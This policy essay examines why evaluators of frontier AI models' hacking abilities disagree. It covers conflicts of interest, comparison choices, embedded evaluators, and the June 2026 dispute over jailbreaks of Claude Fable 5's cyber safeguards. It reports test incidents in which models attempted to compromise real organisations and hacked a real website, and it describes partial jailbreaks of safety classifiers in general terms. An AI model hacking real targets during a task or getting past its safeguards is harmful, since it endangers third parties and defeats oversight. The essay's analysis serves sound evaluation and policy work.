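AISI has no obvious stake in whether American or Chinese companies lead, but it needs companies to keep giving it access to their models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI. Finding such flaws for developers helps AISI keep its access, while its funding presumably depends on ministers believing that the risks are serious. These motives could bias its assessments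 towards either reassurance or alarm.

Irregular works for the developers whose models it tests. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked OpenAI about commissioned outside testing, the company named Pattern Labs (Irregular's name at the time), METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes. Irregular could lose work over a harsh report, but also over a lenient one if the model later did damage.

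Security firms have products to sell. Semgrep's product came first in the company's own table, and AISLE claimed in June that its system was beating Mythos on several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Both firms gain if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model.

University groups need computing time and access to models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so Lee and Brumley needed the company's cooperation to include it in ExploitBench. Running one model three times on each of 41 bugs, at about $204 a run, cost about $25,000, which makes free credits from a developer tempting. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but on its *Featured Research* page it acknowledges receiving access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A group that annoys a developer risks losing such help when the next model comes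 out.

### From a preference to a biased result

To show that an evaluator's interests biased its verdict, a critic needs three premises:

1. The evaluator prefers a particular result.
2. Its method leaves enough room for choice to produce that result.
3. It used that room to favour the result.

Critics often show that an evaluator's institution prefers a particular result, but go no further. Such a preference is easy to show for the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. In October 2025, after CAISI reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had beaten DeepSeek's on 19 benchmarks, Commerce Secretary Lutnick posted that "DeepSeek lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reports that he also thanked President Trump for the AI Action Plan. Lutnick later cited the Kimi K3 assessment,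 too, as proof of American leadership.

His posts are good evidence of what the department wants to hear, but poor evidence that CAISI's testers bent their results to provide it. Lutnick would probably celebrate a favourable result either way. Suppose he would do so 95% of the time after a biased test and 90% of the time after an honest one, and a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of bias, which is odds of 0.25:

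new odds = 0.25 × (0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.264

Those odds are a probability of about 21%, so the reader should hardly change their mind.

The K3 assessment also shows how much room evaluators have in choosing comparison models. Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that UK AISI / CAISI compared K3 with "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" but didn't name them. The unnamed models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for K3. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had named the three American models it compared with GLM-5.2, and their ExploitBench scores average 45.3%. K3 trails the unnamed group by 44 points but would have trailed those three by only about 13. K3's lack of any full code executions also looks less significant given that GPT-5.5 had none in the shared scaffold on Carnegie Mellon's leaderboard.

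Comparing K3 with the strongest models available is a reasonable way to measure how far it trails the frontier. Leaving out those models' names is harder to justify, because readers can't tell whether ordinary customers could use them, which checkpoints the testers had, or whether one outstanding model pulled up the average. If there were two models, an average of 76.2% could mean that both scored 76.2%, or that one scored 57.2% and the other 95.2%. The assessment doesn't explain the omission, though there may be an innocent reason, such as a developer that agreed to an average but not to a published score for its own model.

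It is much harder to show that CAISI used its discretion against Chinese models, because its choices didn't mostly favor one side. Switching off filters raised the American models' scores, and comparing K3 with very strong models widened the gap. But CAISI also used the prompt that Z.ai recommends, which raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, and averaged ARC-AGI-2 results in a way that lowered both American models' scores.

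Evaluators with different interests also placed GLM-5.2 at a similar level. If CAISI had understated the model's capability, it should have placed it lower than AISI did. But CAISI's placement matched the more favourable of AISI's two results, and AISI's other result, from its cyber ranges, was lower. Irregular's similar placement is weaker evidence because Irregular works with American companies that compete with Z.ai. CAISI and AISI aren't fully independent either, since they share software and have a memorandum of understanding on research and testing.

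Some of the other placements lean the way the evaluators' interests would predict. SaferAI, which argues against releasing dangerous capabilities openly, put GLM-5.2 close to the frontier. Semgrep, which sells a system that works with several models, found that a cheap open model beat Claude Code. But refusals and a narrow test explain most of what is odd about those results. The DeepSeek V4 Pro result fits the suspicion about CAISI best, but differences in what CAISI and AISI tested probably explain most of the gap between their results.

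### Bias in what gets tested and published

Accurate measurements can still give the public a skewed picture. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but its best-known public reports cover Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Readers of those reports learn much more about how far China is behind than about the harm the newest American models could do, for example to a hospital.

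Officials can also choose which results to release. Suppose CAISI measured the lags of six Chinese models as 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 months, an average of 5. If officials released only the reports on the three models furthest behind, the published average would be 7 months, even though each report was accurate.

There is some evidence that the administration controls what CAISI publishes. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross asking him to let CAISI publish, and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. Despite the reported pause,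 CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and K3 in July, perhaps because officials made an exception for Chinese models.

If CAISI's findings were filtered before publication, the filter didn't simply favour the United States. The GLM-5.2 report put an open Chinese model only about four months behind in cyber ability, a result that someone trying to hide China's progress would be unlikely to publish. Khanna complains that CAISI has stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Those findings would embarrass Chinese developers, so a department that only wanted to make their models look bad would have kept publishing them.

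Which findings to emphasize is a separate choice, often made by someone other than the tester. Lutnick cited the K3 assessment as proof of American leadership, while Khanna cited it as a warning because it found that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Both findings are in the assessment, so neither man had to dispute its numbers.

### Access as a rival explanation

Evaluators also differ in how much access developers give them, which may explain more of their disagreements than their differing interests do. Differing interests should cause disagreement even when all evaluators have the same model, whereas unequal access should cause it mainly when some have a better version. GLM-5.2 was available to everyone, and evaluators with different interests largely agreed on it. Testers of Mythos Preview had different checkpoints and argued for months. These are only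 two cases, but both fit the access explanation better.

CAISI has unusually good access to models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements cover testing before and after release. They also allow testing in classified environments, where specialists from other agencies can take part. An evaluator with this access may know things it can't publish, such as how a model performs against real government systems. That could explain why the evaluator seems more or less concerned than the public tests justify, but outsiders couldn't check this.

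The agreements are voluntary, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). CAISI's announcement contains no rule about who decides what to publish, and Khanna cites public reporting that CAISI has since taken down documentation about its agreements. Under the June executive order, companies can volunteer a model up to 30 days before its wider release. The order also sets up a separate, classified process for measuring cyber capability, run by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Budd writes that the director of the NSA decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. More of the best-informed testing may therefore happen out of public view. It may also be understaffed, since CISA has lost a third of its staff, according to the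 Brennan Center.

Contracts constrain private evaluators more than classification does. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that it had seen a contract barring an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't ask to approve the full text.

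Access can also create an incentive, as METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They said that they had edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact. The two groups stood by their findings and said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

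This is better evidence that an incentive affected a report than anything Lutnick posted, because it comes from the evaluators themselves. It involves METR, which takes no payment, so refusing a developer's money doesn't remove the pressure. The evaluators described an effect on wording and redaction but reported no change to a measurement. Evaluators can partly address the problem by stating what the redactions removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

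### The test incidents of 2026

In August 2026 it emerged that tests by both AISI and Irregular had affected real organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that AISI recorded 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and hadn't told them not to use it. Irregular's test targeted an invented company, but OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and hacked a real website that shared the company's name.

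These were failures to contain a model, and they don't show that either evaluator scored its tests wrongly. But internet access changes what a test measures, because the model can look up solutions, as K3 did. A source told Axios that the companies involved had not fully agreed on testing procedures, so each side expected the internet-enabled tests to run differently. If a tester and a developer can misunderstand each other about how a test will run, a published description of the set-up may also leave out something important. A government body and a commercial one both made mistakes, so public funding doesn't guarantee competence.

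The disclosures also show how closely Irregular depends on its clients. AISI gave its own account of its incident and worked with GitHub to clean up after the models, whereas OpenAI described Irregular's incident in an OpenAI blog post. OpenAI (2026) stressed that such tests use lowered safeguards and don't show how its models ordinarily behave, which is true but is also the point a company would most want readers to remember.

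### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside tester who works inside a developer's offices and systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. By early December Anthropic had done more to meet its pledge than OpenAI had.

In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that a team from METR had started work. The team has six members, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and its access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data and model architecture remain off limits. OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo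 Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a good deal, as these four arrangements show:

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, close to employee level | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
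| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, selected models and tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that outsiders see too little. Embedding could have helped with several disputes over cyber scores. For example, someone working inside Anthropic in April could have found out which checkpoint of Mythos Preview each tester had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will let its assessors see checkpoints and training data where an evaluation needs them. A tester with the training data could check whether it included write-ups of the bugs in ExploitBench, which no outside grader can do.

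Critics reply that the company decides which assessors get in and what they see. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. But Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

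Business ties are a more familiar worry. Anthropic writes that an independent evaluator shouldn't hold equity in or depend on the company it evaluates. But Anthropic pays Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer, a standard Accenture seems not to meet.

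Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on staff to point out what a test missed will learn less if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking.

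OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, a critic says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots as a first step but concludes they don't meet the pledge.

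Even METR's stronger position at Anthropic has practical limits. The security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

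So far, embedding has done little to resolve disagreements about hacking ability. OpenAI's pilots focus on whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would catch them if they didn't. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report cover misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio's covers chemical and biological weapons. An embedded team would also need access to several companies to compare their models on equal terms. In October, the developers were discussing a rule against evaluators working inside two of them at once. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no such rule seems to bind it as an organisation, but a rule could still stop the same person from testing both companies' models.

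## What policymakers can conclude when assessments conflict

Officials often have to act before testers agree. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, after learning that researchers had reportedly got past its cyber safeguards. Other testers had attacked the same or very similar safeguards, with no success to partial success. The parties largely agreed on how well the underlying model could hack, so they argued mostly about how much a partial bypass matters.

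### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released the model in two forms on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners, while the public got Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights, but classifiers screen its conversations and redirect requests that look like hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Two days later Amazon, a rival of Anthropic and a major investor in it, told officials that its researchers had bypassed those safeguards and reached abilities that threatened national security, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls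 to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the order unprecedented. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they work only on particular requests, but a *universal* one lets the user work as if the safeguards weren't there. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow one. It also said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

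AISI's findings, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), were less reassuring. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still trying when Anthropic released the model.

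Anthropic's claim and AISI's finding are compatible, since AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak but had not yet achieved one. But Anthropic changed its emphasis within three days. It mentioned AISI's progress in its launch post, in the same sentence as the failures of other outside testers, but left it out of its statement of 12 June.

| Party | Main claim | Public evidence in mid-June |
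|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and reached dangerous abilities | Press reports citing unnamed sources |
| Commerce Department | Foreign access to both models needs a licence | A letter that gave no basis for the restrictions |
| Anthropic | Nobody has found a universal jailbreak, and the reported one is narrow | Its system card and statements |
| AISI | It has made progress towards a universal jailbreak | A short interim statement in Anthropic's system card |
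| More than 100 security specialists and executives | Fable 5 isn't uniquely good at finding flaws | An open letter |

The disagreement was over how hard it would be for a member of the public to get Mythos-level help out of Fable 5. There was little dispute about raw capability. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, and AISI, which had early checkpoints, rated the two about equal. Each model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Neither completed Doing Life, a newer AISI range with 23 steps and some basic defences, though Mythos 5 reached step 21. Anthropic thought the unfiltered model was too dangerous for general release.

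### Why the safeguard tests seemed to disagree

Effort and version affect tests of safeguards as well as tests of capability. One outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent Fable 5 single harmful questions, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. AISI got answers to single questions within hours. Most likely, AISI's testers built a new jailbreak, while the partner tested resistance to old ones. Attackers can use old jailbreaks or build new ones, so AISI's result is the better guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

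Anthropic also cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, testers spent those hours, and made about 100,000 attempts, attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. The bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. At the same rate, those submissions would represent about 20 hours of work, though the private testers may well have spent longer on each attempt. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, did get Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite those safeguards, after five days of adapting its approach to the launch version.

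AISI warned against using its timings to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long attacks. Both "broken within hours" and "no universal jailbreak found" would therefore be poor summaries of its result.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an exploit for one of them, and Anthropic reports that every model it tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the demonstration gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get from other models.

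The bypass may still have been harmful. As with a saturated benchmark, success on a task that every model can do doesn't show whether the same technique would have unlocked something harder. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but outsiders can't check this without Amazon's full report or a test of the technique on harder tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the best case for the government's concern. Anthropic had judged the model too great a cyber risk to release publicly without safeguards, so if users could easily get past them, the public version would carry much the same risk.

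The government may also have had evidence that it didn't publish. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* summarizes a WIRED report in which officials said that the National Security Agency had found ways to disable Fable 5's safeguards. Some of the officials' complaints were about timing rather than test results. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* describes their anger that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government could set up the clearinghouse planned in its June executive order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

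The department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the fix probably did more to close a gap in the safeguards than to keep that information from anyone.

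Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, testers in Lutnick's department thought highly of the safeguards that his order treated as inadequate. The two positions are compatible, because safeguards can be strong overall and still fail on one type of request. The government never published how much failure it would tolerate.

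The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of the Amazon demonstration. It gives weaker support to the claim that the launch safeguards were good enough. AISI's partial jailbreak is more directly relevant to that claim than anything publicly known about the Amazon demonstration.

### Three rules for acting on conflicting results

Policymakers could act on the highest credible result, because successes are stronger evidence than failures. Under this rule, a developer also couldn't outweigh one hard test by commissioning ten easy ones. For Fable 5, officials would plan for attackers as capable as AISI's testers, who within a few days got the model to produce several steps of an attack.

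The highest result tends to rise with the number of testers, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model's true success rate on an attack is 30%, and five testers each give it ten attempts. Each tester has about a 15% chance of seeing five or more successes, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 56% (1 − 0.85⁵), so the highest result will usually overstate the success rate. The problem is worse with safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that AISI found every system it had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. An official who treated any credible bypass as disqualifying would have to block every model, which was Anthropic's main objection to the June order.

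A second rule is to follow the assessment with the best-documented method. Readers can check a documented test for errors that distort scores, such as a wrong checkpoint, a tight token limit or a lenient grader. The rule also gives evaluators a reason to publish their settings. A government that restricts a product based on an undocumented result is asking the public, and possibly a court, to trust a result they can't check.

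But good documentation doesn't make a test accurate or relevant. A thoroughly documented benchmark run on a small budget will still miss what a patient attacker could do. AISI withholds details of its most dangerous tasks for good reason, and intelligence agencies publish almost nothing, so weighting assessments by their documentation would discount some of the best-informed testers. It would also favour whoever has the resources to write the most. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had the most to lose and published by far the fullest account, a system card of more than 300 pages.

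A third approach is to combine the results. Each tester has only part of the evidence, and errors in different directions partly cancel out. Taken together, the tests of Fable 5 are more useful to an official than any one of them. They suggest that a skilled team could get answers to individual questions fairly quickly and could sometimes get parts of an attack, but couldn't reliably get a complete one.

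A combined assessment is only as sound as the reasons for its weights, though. The unnamed partner's 0% and AISI's partial success measured resistance to different jailbreaks, so their average would not measure resistance to either. An average can also obscure the most important result. If nine testers fail to complete an attack and a tenth succeeds under realistic conditions, the attack is possible, despite the 10% success rate.

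### How the cost of mistakes changes the best rule

None of these rules is always best, because restricting a harmless model and leaving a dangerous one available do different amounts of damage. Suppose a government assesses 100 models, of which 20 could do serious harm and 80 could not. Three testers label each model "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The best-documented tester correctly labels 90% of the dangerous models, and the other two correctly label 60% each. Each tester mislabels 10% of the harmless models, and their mistakes are independent.

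The government could restrict a model when any of the three testers calls it dangerous, when the best-documented tester does, or when at least two do. The first rule misses a dangerous model only if all three testers miss it, which happens for 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.3 models, but it needlessly restricts 80 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 21.7 harmless ones. The last three columns of the table give each rule's weighted total of errors, counting each needless restriction as 1 and each missed dangerous model as 1, 5 or 20.

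| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Cost if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest result | 0.3 | 21.7 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 28.1 |
| Best-documented tester | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 48.0 |
| At least two testers | 4.2 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 23.0 | 85.4 |

When missing a dangerous capability is as harmful as a needless restriction, requiring two testers to agree before restricting does the least harm. Once a miss is about 2.7 times as harmful as a needless restriction, following the best-documented tester does less harm, and above about 8 times, acting on the highest result does the least.

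The middle rule is the best choice in its range only because its tester is more accurate. If the best-documented tester also caught only 60% of dangerous models, requiring two testers to agree would be better at every cost. Officials who prefer a well-documented result are therefore assuming that a tester who reports carefully also tests carefully, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

A government that can estimate the probability *p* that a model is dangerous can compare the costs directly. Restricting is the cheaper choice if:

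*p* > cost of a needless restriction / (cost of a needless restriction + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a needless restriction are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 5% (1/21). Two officials who hold these different views should reach opposite decisions even if they agree on every test result and on *p* = 20%. Some of the argument over Fable 5 may have come from this kind of difference.

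Officials can't easily estimate the harm from suspending a model or from leaving it available. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the former White House cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster argues that the suspension slowed defenders during the short period they have to prepare. A cyber lawyer quoted there adds that companies may stop volunteering models for government tests if they think an inaccurate test can shut down a product. To estimate the harm from leaving a model available, officials have to guess at attacks that haven't happened.

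Policymakers can choose a milder restriction, which does less harm if it proves unnecessary. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A short staged release gives testers more time and takes nothing away from existing users, so policymakers can justify it with weaker evidence than they would need for a ban that takes a model away from everyone, as the Fable 5 order did in practice.

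### Which evidence suits which decision

Releasing a closed model is the easiest decision to revise, because the developer can add filters or withdraw the model later. For this decision, officials need scores with safeguards off and tests of how hard the safeguards are to defeat. In one internal Anthropic test, an automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of offensive tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Fable 5 was much harder to misuse in that test than models already on sale. But Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 could usually do, so that failures would reflect blocked requests instead of a lack of skill. The 5% therefore doesn't show how often an attacker could reach the abilities that only a Mythos-class model has, and one such success could do more harm than many of the successes with Opus 4.8.

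An open-weight release is permanent, and test results with safeguards on are close to irrelevant. The decision should rest on a serious attempt to find the most the model can do without safeguards, including after retraining it for hacking, because attackers will have years to improve on a low score. Acting on the highest credible result makes most sense in this case. Officials also need to know which models people can already download, because blocking a new model doesn't protect anyone if it adds nothing to an existing one.

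Export controls depend on the claim that foreign users couldn't get the same ability elsewhere. The right test is to run the same tasks on the restricted model and on the best models available abroad. By that standard, the case for restricting Mythos 5 in the June order was much stronger than the case for restricting Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so denying foreigners that part of Fable 5's ability gained little. For Mythos 5, the stronger case rests on exploitation, since even in July the joint government test found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Chrome.

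Officials also need evidence about *diversion*, the risk that a product reaches someone who shouldn't have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited the department's evaluation of diversion risks when he lifted the controls. An ExploitBench score can't measure that risk, which depends on how well a company checks its customers and protects their accounts. A rule about nationality also doesn't address concerns about jailbreaks very well, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak too.

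Warnings to defenders can be based on much less evidence. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios. One well-checked success on a realistic target is enough to justify a warning like that, even if other testers failed, because if the warning proves early, companies will have installed some patches sooner than they had to.

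A warning should match the skill that testers observed. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, told Bloomberg Government that there is a huge gap between understanding a vulnerability and using it to achieve something in a real operation. If models are getting better at finding flaws, software makers need to prepare for more bug reports. If the models are also getting better at exploiting flaws, everyone who runs the software has less time to install each patch.

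### Making results comparable

Evaluators have tried to reduce avoidable disagreements by sharing tools. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* announced the release of its Inspect software for anyone to use in May 2024, and CAISI has since used it to run its own tests. Testers who use the same software can exchange tasks, rerun each other's experiments and compare logs in one format. Two tests run with Inspect can still differ in their token limits, prompts and scoring rules.

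Joint tests go further, since the partners have to agree on the settings. AISI and CAISI did this for Kimi K3. The international network of government AI institutes, to which both their countries belong, has also run joint exercises. One in 2025 tested AI agents on tasks that included cybersecurity, mainly to study how to test agents rather than to rank the models. Such exercises are most informative when several teams run the same model and then change one setting at a time. If a score moves by 15 points when only the token limit changes, officials know that a 10-point gap between two published reports with different limits could come from the limits alone.

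In January 2026, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, released draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. It encourages evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, and to report their settings and uncertainty. Better reporting wouldn't make testers agree, but it would let readers see why they disagree. In the K3 assessment, for example, better reporting would have meant naming the American comparison models.

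For jailbreaks, there was no common measure at all when the Fable 5 dispute began. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

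On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two of the June proposal's four criteria. AISI's jailbreak might score higher on the second, since AISI got answers in several areas of hacking and was extending the technique to longer attacks. A shared scale would have made it easier to see that the two findings differed in seriousness. But Anthropic has an interest in the design, because its own defence in June relied on the first criterion. The proposal also gave no formula for combining the four scores, so two assessors could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

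Shared methods can also spread errors. Suppose five testers each measure a model's success rate with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the five has an error of about 4.5 points. If they share a scaffold that handles long tasks badly, their errors will be correlated. For *n* testers, each with error *s*, and a correlation of ρ (rho) between any two of them:

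error of the average = *s* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ)

If the testers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error in their average is about 7.7 points instead of 4.5, and adding testers could not bring it below 7.1. The results would also agree more closely than independent results would, so officials might become more confident just when they should be less so. To guard against this, evaluators can first run one common test with identical settings to check whether the teams measure consistently. Each team can then try to beat the result in its own way, which shows how much the common method misses.

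### What the rules say when assessors disagree

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer sends any outside reports to the European Commission's AI Office along with its own report. It decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge that decision. The code has no procedure for choosing between an internal result and an external one that contradicts it.

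Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 also rely on outside assessors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require assessors to register with the state before auditing AI systems. Registration can keep out auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but when two registered auditors disagree, a regulator still has to decide which one to believe.

The power Lutnick used in June comes from export law and doesn't depend on outside assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers the controls, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the export order and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026). *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick, described the order as a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole American AI industry. The June executive order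 may produce more conflicts between assessments because it divides the testing of new models among several security agencies.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary that discloses Andrew Ng's seat on Amazon's board, argues that if governments do intervene in releases, companies should know in advance what standard they have to meet. Such a standard would also have to cover conflicting results. For example, it could state which restrictions an official may impose based on one assessor's finding, how long they may last, and what further test would lift them. Anthropic could then have known in June whether it had to show that the reported technique was harmless, that it no longer worked, or that no technique worked, which is probably impossible to show for any current model.

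A procedure for handling disagreements is useful only if more than one assessor can test the model. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI pre-release access, although similar American organisations did get it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In June, AISI's short statement had been the main public evidence from an independent body that Fable 5's safeguards could partly fail.
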